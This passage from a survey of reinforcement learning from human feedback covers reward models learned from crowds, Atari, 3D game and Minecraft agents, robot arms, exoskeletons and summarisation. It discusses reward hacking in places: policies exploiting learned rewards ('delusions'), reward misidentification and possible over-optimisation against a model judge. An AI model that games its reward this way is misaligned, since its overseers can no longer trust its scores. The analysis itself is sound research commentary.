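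Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the reversed teachers. The researchers start with equal trust in every teacher and a reward of zero everywhere, so the majority decides. In 200 trials of the reward learning alone, the method always learned the right reward from three good teachers and one reversed one, but never from one good teacher and three reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues warn that people who disagree with the majority may want something else, in which case reversing their answers would override a valid preference.

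### Crowd workers instead of a program

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers read a task description and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs with known answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. When they checked this procedure on a driving task, the crowd's labels agreed with the researchers' labels 98% of the time.

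Unlike PEBBLE, these agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The reward model was trained on the crowd's comparisons and assigned a reward to every recorded step. An algorithm then trained a policy on the labelled recordings without acting in the simulator, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over three runs for one such algorithm, implicit Q-learning. In the first three rows, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The last row is a success rate.

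| Tasks | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking and running (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Steering a four-legged robot through mazes (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3 scenarios) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The crowd did about as well as the program on the first two groups, somewhat worse on the robot hand and better on driving. The researchers wrote the driving reward by hand, with eight components. The crowd labels beat it only in the left-turn scenario, where success rose from 53% to 70%, and did worse in the other two scenarios.

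Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on five Atari games and report that agents trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on synthetic labels in every game. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout it was large, at 33.5 points against 3.0, though agents trained on the true reward scored 79.9. The researchers suggest that people notice details that a score doesn't capture, but they didn't test this. The comparison is also limited as evidence about crowds in general, because their filter kept the labels that best agreed with the researchers.

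Conservative Q-learning, another algorithm in the same study, averaged 2 on the robot-hand tasks with the true reward and 42 with synthetic labels. Those labels came from the true reward, so they can't have contained more information about the goal. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm works poorly with the size or shape of the original reward. A higher score with a learned reward than with the true one is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

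### When a worthless reward does as well

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on some fixed-data benchmarks an uninformative reward, such as the same number at every step, trains about as good a policy as the true reward does. On those benchmarks, a high score, even one that matches the true reward's, is almost no evidence of what the reward model has learned.

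Li and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. An offline algorithm can't test actions that its data don't cover, so most such algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to unfamiliar actions. Suppose the data show a robot walking, with a reward of 0 at every step, and the algorithm values each step outside the data at −1. Over 100 steps, the estimated total is 0 if the agent keeps to the recorded behaviour, and −90 if it lurches into an unfamiliar posture after ten steps and spends the other 90 outside the data. The agent therefore walks, although the reward doesn't depend on walking.

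The researchers found that on many benchmark datasets, policies trained on the true reward with its sign reversed still performed well. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, any reward from a certain class leads to a near-optimal policy. The effect depends on which behaviors the data leaves out, because if it contained as much falling as walking, an agent could stay within the data and still fall.

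Training the same algorithm on the same data with a worthless reward, as a control, can expose the problem. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reward used in training | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | 80 | 80 |
| Learned reward | 76 | 76 |
| Constant reward | 72 | 12 |
| Gain from the learned reward | 4 | 64 |

The third row shows that the learned reward adds 64 points on B but only 4 on A, and the 4-point gain could easily be chance. Without that row, the two benchmarks would look identical, because the learned reward reaches 95% of the true reward's score on both. Scoring random actions as 0, as Yuan and colleagues do, does not replace this control, because an agent trained on a constant reward may act far from randomly.

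The main comparisons in *Uni-RLHF* have no such row. On one half-cheetah dataset, implicit Q-learning scored 48 with the true reward, 47 with synthetic labels and 43 with crowd labels. This could mean that both learned rewards were good or that any reward would have produced similar scores. In Breakout, by contrast, the score went from 3 to 34 to 80 with the same data and algorithm, so the reward must have mattered.

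Shin and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing better tasks. An earlier paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), screened a popular collection of datasets for tasks on which a zero or constant reward fails, then tested reward learning on those and on several tasks designed for the purpose. The problem affects training with fresh experience less because, as Li and colleagues note, online algorithms are known to be sensitive to the reward.

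Online experiments still need a control when the learned reward is only part of the agent's total reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) added a reward learned from 350 human comparisons to an ordinary task reward, in a simulator where a vehicle drives around obstacles. The vehicle reached its goal 77.5% of the time with the combined reward and 67.5% of the time with the task reward alone, so most of the success did not depend on the human feedback. The ten-point gain is based on only four test scenes.

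### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Researchers often test a reward model on held-out comparisons, meaning ones it didn't see in training. Tien and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that reward models for three benchmark tasks did well on this test, but policies trained with them behaved badly. Irrelevant details in the observations, errors in the labels and missing information about the state all made this failure more likely.

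*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the game CoinRun as an example of a related failure. The player has to fetch a coin that always lies to the right, so an agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin. Comparisons from such levels would rarely distinguish the two goals. A reward model that scored running right would predict nearly all of them correctly, including the held-out ones, since those come from the same levels. It would go wrong only when a policy reached a situation in which the coin was not to the right. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, so it tends to lead the policy into such situations.

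McKinney and colleagues found that frozen reward models often fail to train new agents. This supports the same conclusion, because a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the original agent doesn't measure how it scores the behaviour of an agent that has just started training.

The usual reply, as in the Atari work, is that online feedback corrects such errors during training. Even if it does, the final learned reward may not be suitable for training another agent.

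*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* offers some evidence that a corrected reward can be used to train new agents. The method uses comparisons to correct a flawed hand-written reward. The researchers trained new agents from scratch on the corrected rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and a pandemic, and the new policies were close to optimal in all three. In the blood-sugar simulation, however, performance fell when a new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limit shouldn't be necessary if the corrected reward fully described the goal.

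## Agents in 3D game worlds judged by people

Almost all the Atari games and simulated robots had a true reward, even when the learner had no access to it, but a request such as "Put the ball close to the box" has none. In this example from Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the closest place is inside the box, but the speaker probably wants the ball beside it. When people make up requests as they go, nobody can write a program in advance to score them all, so people have to judge the results too.

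Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where hundreds of objects are rearranged for each session. In each five-minute session, one player, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions and answers by text chat. A setter might ask the solver to arrange yellow fruit in a row or put a tissue roll in the bathtub.

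The agent first learned to imitate human solvers, because an untrained agent moves at random and talks nonsense, which gives people nothing useful to judge. People then acted as setters for the imitating agent, and raters watched the recordings.

### Comparing moments within one session

The 2017 method would have shown raters clips from two sessions and asked which was better. But two Playhouse sessions can differ in their rooms, requests and conversations, and it is hard to say whether a correct answer about the colour of a chair is better than a half-finished tower. Abramson and colleagues call this comparing apples and oranges. Starting both sessions identically would help only a little, because long interactions diverge anyway.

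Raters scrolled through one session from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments in it. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the setter asked for an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark, while picking up something else deserved a negative one. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. Most sessions had only one rater.

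Each mark yields comparisons between moments in the same session. If a positive mark lies between an earlier moment s and a later moment t, the researchers assume that the rater prefers the situation at t. The reward model gives each moment a utility U, based on everything the solver has seen and heard so far, and predicts

P(t over s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(U(t) − U(s)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the utilities of two moments in place of the summed rewards of two clips. A negative mark reverses the preference. If both kinds of mark lie between two moments, the software ignores the pair, and if there are no marks between them, training pulls the two utilities together. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

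reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the utility is 0 when the setter asks for the duck, 1.5 when the solver picks it up, 1 after a wrong turn and 3 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are the changes in utility, +1.5, −0.5 and +2. They add up to 3, the final utility minus the starting one, because the intermediate values cancel.

An agent that picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again should therefore earn no extra reward from the repetition. In the 2018 Atari work, by contrast, every repeated hit of the ball earned more reward. The agent could still gain from repetition, however, because the utility depends on the session's whole history and could rise slightly each time.

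The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted the marks themselves and used each predicted mark as a reward of +1 or −1. Agents trained on these rewards did better than agents trained by imitation alone but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

### Live instructions and towers

Reinforcement learning takes more practice than people can supervise live, so the software recreated the starting layout of a recorded session and replayed the human setter's movements and words while the agent acted freely. The agent also kept imitating human solvers throughout.

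People then gave the trained agent live instructions and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human solvers. It also succeeded more often and faster than the agent trained only by imitation. On a programmed test of putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with further training.

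The RLHF agent did better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters when people judged how each handled 162 situations. The researchers took these situations from sessions in which setters were trying to challenge an agent, and had each agent continue from there.

The reward model stayed fixed during this training, as in the Atari tests where frozen reward models failed, but here people confirmed that the agent had improved. Continued imitation probably helped by keeping the agent close to behaviour that raters had already seen. Abramson and colleagues still describe such reward models as local, meaning that their scores are useful only near the current policy's behaviour. They say that further training needs more marks.

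The researchers ran two rounds of training on one task, building towers. People asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 sessions, and raters marked the recordings. The researchers trained a reward model and a new agent, collected another 66,000 sessions with that agent, and repeated the process with all the data. According to Google DeepMind, the success rate rose from 28% for the imitation agent to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for human players.

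The second round used newer behaviour and more than twice as much data. Raters did not mark another 66,000 sessions with the original agent as a control, so the experiment can't show how much of the second gain came from judging the improved agent's behaviour rather than from the extra data.

### Good on the tests, poor with people

The researchers also trained an agent on programmed rewards for six simple tasks: going to an object, lifting one, placing one beside another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something was present. This agent did well on programmed tests of those skills, but people rated it poorly in the 162 situations taken from human sessions.

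The comparison doesn't establish that human judgement makes a better reward than a program does, because the two agents also practised different requests. One practised six kinds of request in machine-generated wording, while the other practised requests that people had thought up. Abramson and colleagues suspect that the first agent couldn't cope with the variety of requests. The effects of the reward and the practice requests are hard to separate in practice, because a program can reward only the requests that its programmer foresaw.

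The human-trained agent had little chance to practise real conversation, because a recorded setter can't answer a clarifying question. When the researchers replaced the recordings with a second agent that imitated setters, the resulting solvers did equally well with live people but worse in the difficult recorded situations. RLHF improved question answering less than movement and object handling.

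Raters also tend to mark what they can see going right or wrong at that moment, and every mark counts equally. The researchers warn that this could make agents short-sighted. For example, the instructions told raters to mark the solver down for knocking over other objects, but an agent might have to do that to clear a blocked path. If raters have usually marked an action down, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

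### Minecraft with ten hours of feedback

Few research groups can collect five million marks, and the MineRL BASALT competitions tested what outside teams could do in Minecraft with at most ten hours of human feedback during training. The organisers set four tasks with no reward function: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen up animals beside a village, and build a house in the village's style. They supplied recordings of people doing each task. Human judges compared videos of the entries, and a rating system similar to Elo turned their choices into scores.

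Preference learning didn't beat imitation in either year. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams in 2021 used online human feedback. The winners combined hand-written rules with networks trained on labelled images and recorded play, and the runners-up relied on imitation alone.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, had built a system like the 2018 Atari one but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. Instead, its software generated labels by rule, ranking human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent on it produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted its imitation agent. The failure is weak evidence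 about real human feedback, because a reward model can predict these labels by recognising human play or the end of an episode, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

The 2022 competition provides a better test because two teams used human comparisons. Entrants started from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in videos. The scores below are averages over the four tasks and come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

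| Entry | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Hand-written scripts, trained image detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Modified imitation | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus human comparisons | −0.36 |
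| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The two preference-based entries performed about as well as plain imitation. Judges called between 28% and 44% of pairs a draw, depending on the task, and KAIROS scored slightly above the baseline on two tasks and below it on the other two. Both teams won research prizes, which the competition's advisers awarded for promising ideas even when scores were low.

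These results suggest that a few hours of comparisons will not readily improve an imitation agent. They are weaker evidence about what the method could do with more resources, because each finalist's training had to fit into four days on a single graphics card, and KABasalt spent much of its effort making incompatible software work together. The teams also differed in too many ways for their ranking to isolate the effect of preference learning.

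### Choosing one route in a commercial game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Microsoft that, like the Minecraft work, started with a model that already imitated human players. The researchers used *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for consoles. Players start on an island and run to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the map. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad.

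A program generated the comparisons. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, ranked runs that reached no pad last, and broke ties in favour of the faster run. These synthetic labels let the researchers test the language-model training recipe in a modern 3D game without relying on a designer's judgements.

An agent that had imitated 9,875 hours of human play reached any pad 56% of the time. Training it to imitate 300 successful runs raised this to 89%, before any preference learning. As with language models, the reward model started as a copy of the agent's network. After about 100 comparisons, it was over 90% accurate on new runs. A reward model built on random features of the images did worse at every amount of data.

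After about a day of reinforcement learning, the agent went consistently to the left pad, but the same training got it to the right pad only about 40% of the time. The researchers traced the difference to how the agent behaved after imitation learning. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began at the starting points on the right, so from half the starting points it almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded.

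Jelley and colleagues fixed this by adding a step before reinforcement learning, in which the agent imitated the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably in the same training time. The 300 curated runs had made the agent more competent but also less varied.

### Models as judges

In more recent game research, AI models do much of the judging that people used to do. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini that follows instructions in many commercial 3D games. The agent learned mostly from recorded human play, then from reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. To keep improving in an unfamiliar game, it used one Gemini model to set tasks and another to score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The human contribution to this reward was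 a small set of comparisons that the researchers used to adjust the scoring instructions.

In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game absent from the earlier training, the agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed the success threshold of 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. But the model that awarded those scores had also supplied the training reward, so the gains may reflect over-optimisation. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the researchers gave the instructions themselves. An agent trained this way on a wider range of tasks got much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The SIMA Team still had people evaluate the main agent on tasks that no program could check, with five ratings for each video.

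In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can replace human judges. They wanted a racing agent that wins while driving fairly. A language model wrote several reward functions as code, and the researchers trained an agent on each of the most promising ones. A second model compared the agents in pairs and picked the best. One of the researchers then wrote comments on that agent, and the language model used them to write the next set of reward functions.

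The judging model agreed 74% of the time with people who knew the game, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. The people saw only the video, but the model also had numerical data about each race. Without that data, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

Replacing a person's written comments with a language model's was harder. All ten final agents stayed within the researchers' limits on collisions and time off the track when a person wrote the comments, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote them.

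## Physical robots trained from people's judgements

A game agent can practise on many computers at once and be restarted with almost no effort, but a robot arm has to practise in real time. At 20 seconds an attempt, a million attempts would take one arm about 230 days of continuous practice. Somebody also has to put the objects back after each attempt, never in quite the same place, and an arm that explores at random can damage itself or its surroundings.

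Some algorithms that work in simulation are impractical on physical robots. PPO, for example, needs a constant supply of fresh experience, and Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, consider it too wasteful for real robots. Robotics researchers usually start from human demonstrations and reuse old recordings, and many keep a person at the controls during training.

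### Drawing a curve of progress

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, kept everything their robot arm recorded, including runs steered by people, runs by earlier policies, and hours of scripted gripper movements to random places. To teach a new task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, they used a method called reward sketching, in which a person scrubbed through a recorded episode and drew a curve beneath it. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, showed how close the robot was to finishing, and values in a band at the top meant success. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

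People agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but not about how high to draw the curve. The reward model therefore learned from rankings within each episode, much like the one trained on marked moments in the Playhouse. If one moment's sketch was more than 0.2 higher than another's, the loss penalized the model unless its predicted reward was at least 0.1 higher. For example, if the sketched heights were 0.7 and 0.3 and the predicted rewards were 0.50 and 0.45, the predicted gap of 0.05 fell short of 0.1 by 0.05, so the loss was 0.05. A second term pushed the predicted rewards for successful moments above 0.9 and those for the rest below 0.7.

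The trained reward model scored the whole archive, and a policy learned from those scores without moving the robot. For stacking, people had sketched rewards for 1,201 of about 38,000 episodes. The researchers then tested the policies on the real arm from ten starting positions in each condition, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Task | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | Unseen objects |
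|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift a green object | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 60% | 40% | 40% |

With only ten attempts, a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. A third policy, for lifting a cloth, succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

Policies trained only on episodes from the target task almost always failed, so they needed recordings from other tasks. The random movements helped but weren't essential. They made the most difference in lifting unseen objects, where success fell from 50% to 20% without them. The researchers didn't compare sketches with other kinds of feedback, so the success rates are evidence for the whole system more than for sketching itself.

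Early policies often behaved badly in ways that the reward model scored highly, which Cabi and colleagues call delusions. A person sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. Two or three rounds were typically enough. The same remedy worked in Atari with online feedback, but here a person had to notice the bad behaviour.

In a separate experiment, the arm learned to plug in a USB stick without using the archive. It started with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 sketches while it practised. Average success over three repeats passed 80% within eight hours.

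Sketching suits tasks that progress visibly towards an end. The researchers say it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters.

### The wearer as judge

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves or supports the wearer's legs, and the wearer is the best judge of whether it walks comfortably. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used wearers' feedback to tune one called Atalante. Engineers had computed a library of stable gaits in advance, so the software only had to find the one each wearer liked best. Choosing a gait this way is a much smaller problem than training a policy to walk, and it avoids trying out unstable movements on a person.

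After each trial, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the previous one and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. For each of 15 step lengths, from 8 to 18 centimetres, the software kept an estimate of the wearer's comfort, f, and its uncertainty about that estimate. It assumed that

P(A over B) = Φ[(f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 × σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the wearer's judgements are. The curve has nearly the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model's. To choose the next gait, the software drew one plausible set of comfort values at random and tried the gait that scored highest in it. Gaits about which it knew little therefore got an occasional trial, while clearly disliked ones dropped out.

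Three able-bodied people each did 20 trials. They then walked with three gaits, which the software rated best, middling and worst, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the software's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. This is good evidence that the software could distinguish gaits people liked from ones they disliked, but weaker evidence that it had found each person's favourite, because the blind test didn't include gaits similar to the one it rated best. Only one wearer tried tuning two features at once.

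In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended preference-based tuning to many gait features by searching along one line at a time, and found that wearers preferred different gaits. *POLAR* (2022) describes preference-based tuning of a two-legged walking robot and a powered artificial leg as well.

Fatigue limits how many comparisons a wearer can make. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons, in sessions of about 20 minutes. The five wearers then chose the tuned settings over random ones 90.7% of the time. Random settings are a weak baseline, and the wearers already knew the device from earlier studies.

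The researchers also report that the tuned exoskeleton cut energy use by about 15% compared with unassisted walking. Only two or three people took part in that test. None of them walked with untuned assistance for comparison, so the saving may have little to do with the tuning. All the wearers in the 2019 and 2026 experiments were able-bodied, but these devices are meant largely for people who have trouble walking.

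### Comparing along named criteria

A single verdict on two long recordings can be hard to give. Suppose that a robot is plating toast. In one attempt it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. With Freeform Preference Learning, people don't have to decide which attempt is better overall:

1. A person watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. The criteria are short phrases, which the person can write.
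2. A reward model receives the video and the name of a criterion, and returns a score. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, one criterion at a time.
3. The software scores every recorded attempt on the main criteria and rescales the scores, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into its instructions. When the robot is put to work, the instructions ask for high scores.

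The last step uses ordinary imitation instead of trial-and-error algorithms such as PPO. The researchers can then record new attempts with the improved policy, collect more comparisons and repeat the process. They still have to choose the target scores, and a target far above anything in the recordings may not produce sensible behaviour.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real arm, making about 20 attempts per task with each policy.

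| Training method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put cube in named bowl | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation plus the robot's own successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

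The headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between averages of 75% and 37% on the four real tasks, although the abstract describes it as a gain across four real and two simulated tasks. The second-best method used success labels, and learning from overall preferences did no better. The table-setting scores probably include partial credit, because their reported error margins are too small for 20 pass-or-fail attempts.

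The design of the cube task favours the new method, because a policy that receives only one overall score can't be told which of three bowls to use and so succeeds about a third of the time. Without that task, the new method beats the runner-up by 33 points. With so few attempts, its lead on the shorts task (55% against 30%) could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for its lead on the toast task.

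Extra labels don't explain the advantage of asking about separate criteria. For toast, people compared 295 pairs on several criteria each, giving about 1,480 answers, and the "more pairs" row used roughly as many overall preferences. People also took less time per answer when judging separate criteria, working about 1.85 times quicker because they gave several answers per viewing.

It is less clear how much it helps to let people name their own criteria. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for every real task except the toast task. For the shorts-folding task, these included the quality of the first, second and third folds, which breaks the job into steps for the reward model. The results therefore support judging criteria separately more than they support letting people choose them.

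In simulation, the new method's advantage depended on the task. When the robot had to put two objects away in the correct order without dropping them, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a policy trained on overall preferences, a gap within the margin of error. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg, but the demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. The new policy combined that speed with the correct peg and took about 250 steps, compared with about 390 for a policy trained on overall preferences.

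### Taking over as a preference

A person supervising a robot often takes over the controls when something is going wrong. Two 2026 systems treat each takeover as a comparison in which the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take. This requires no extra labelling time because the person would have stepped in anyway.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, built their system, PACT, on the earlier HIL-SERL. In both, the robot practises while a person watches and takes over when necessary, and the reward comes only when the task is done. If the robot drifts away from a slot and the person steers it back so that the block goes in, HIL-SERL gives the drift some of the credit.

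PACT uses the takeover to reduce that credit. A network called the critic predicts how much reward will follow each action. If it values the robot's intended action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.6, it has overrated the robot's action by at least 0.2. A second network, trained on 20 demonstrations, finds when the robot began to lose progress before the takeover. PACT then lowers the critic's training targets from that point to the takeover, by about 0.01 at the start and the full 0.2 at the end. It also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

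| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL training (minutes) | PACT training (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick out a banana | 67% | 95% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

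The share of time under human control also fell, from 47% to 32%. In a test on block insertion, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% with both changes, 80% without the direct pull on the policy and 60% without the correction to the critic. The researchers don't report how many attempts they used to calculate the success rates, and they compared PACT only with HIL-SERL.

That comparison may flatter PACT. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested HIL-SERL alongside four other methods, and it was far from the best on their two harder tasks. Their own system, OHP-RL, also treats takeovers as comparisons but varies how much they count. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the person's influence in each situation. Where people have taken over, its target is

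gate = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Q(person's action) − Q(policy's action)))]

where Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. If the person's action is worth 2 more, the target is 0.88. Once the policy has learned an action worth 2 more than the person's, the target is 0.12, so a robot that has overtaken its teacher can largely ignore the old correction. In situations without takeovers, training pushes the gate towards zero.

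| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger (imitates corrections) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO (learns from takeovers without a task reward) | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified (comparisons affect only the critic) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI (adds imitation of corrections to reinforcement learning) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

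These are success rates without human help. Mo and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, so OHP-RL's two-point lead over SILRI on the sandbag task may be due to chance. The gap was wider in a further test, where operators only moved the arm out of danger instead of back on course. SILRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. OHP-RL's greater tolerance of rough corrections is useful because people often give them.

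The preference signal was not enough by itself. Without the part of its training that pursued the task reward, OHP-RL rang the bell only 34% of the time. Unlike RLHF, neither OHP-RL nor PACT learns its reward from comparisons. The reward marks success at the task, and the takeovers help the robot learn to succeed.

### What a general robot model learned from

A success label records whether an attempt worked, and a correction supplies a better action when something goes wrong. A comparison can rank two attempts even when both succeeded or both failed. These kinds of feedback are easy to confuse because robotics papers use "preference" loosely.

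Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught robots to fold clothes in a preferred style using 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of an unwanted one. People didn't compare the robots' own attempts. The new training method scored best in four of nine tasks, with ten runs per task and large variation between runs. It beat plain imitation in all nine, but the imitation policies hadn't learned from the unwanted demonstrations or started from a model trained on the same garment.

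The company Physical Intelligence trained its general robot model π∗0.6 with success labels and corrections, but no comparisons. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a reward that subtracts one point for each step and many more at the end of a failed attempt. A second network predicts the total still to come. If it predicts −100 before a stretch of ten steps and −80 after it, the stretch has an advantage of −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means the robot progressed faster than predicted. The policy learns from all the data, with each action marked as having a positive or negative advantage, and is given the positive mark when it controls the robot. Expert corrections are always marked positive.

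This training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on varied laundry and espresso-making, and roughly halved the failures. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, because taking over from the robot is disruptive and even experts can't do it consistently or use it to improve speed. The penalty for each step encourages speed without anyone having to judge it.

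Success labels can include some standards of quality. In one laundry test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. But every added standard makes successes rarer, and the label doesn't show which standard a failed attempt missed. In the table-setting experiment by Torne and colleagues, policies trained on success labels put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

General robot models can also learn from comparisons. The real-world policies in Freeform Preference Learning started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Amin and colleagues cite work that used direct preference optimisation to improve a general robot model's picking and placing.

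### Testing outside the laboratory

Among these systems, π∗0.6 has had the most realistic trials. It made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Most of the evidence for learning from comparisons comes from researchers' own laboratories, on tasks they chose. The 2026 exoskeleton was tested outdoors, but with only two or three wearers.

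Results from different laboratories are hard to combine because the laboratories test methods on different tasks, whereas simulated benchmarks give every method the same ones. HIL-SERL succeeded 98% of the time at pressing a bell in one laboratory and 10% of the time at moving a part between pegs in another, so the published success rates can't show whether PACT or OHP-RL is better.

The people involved also affect the results. The share of time a robot spends under human control falls when the robot improves or when the operator becomes more patient. An operator who knows which method is running may also step in sooner with one method than with another.

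The researchers' own tastes can also affect what counts as success. In the table-setting task, a small plate to the left of the main one counted as the most formal arrangement, and a small plate to the right as the least formal. A household with other habits might judge the same robot differently.

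## Summaries compared by human readers

Summary quality is partly a matter of taste, and no program can score it reliably. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from a model trained with RLHF.

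### Labellers who liked copying

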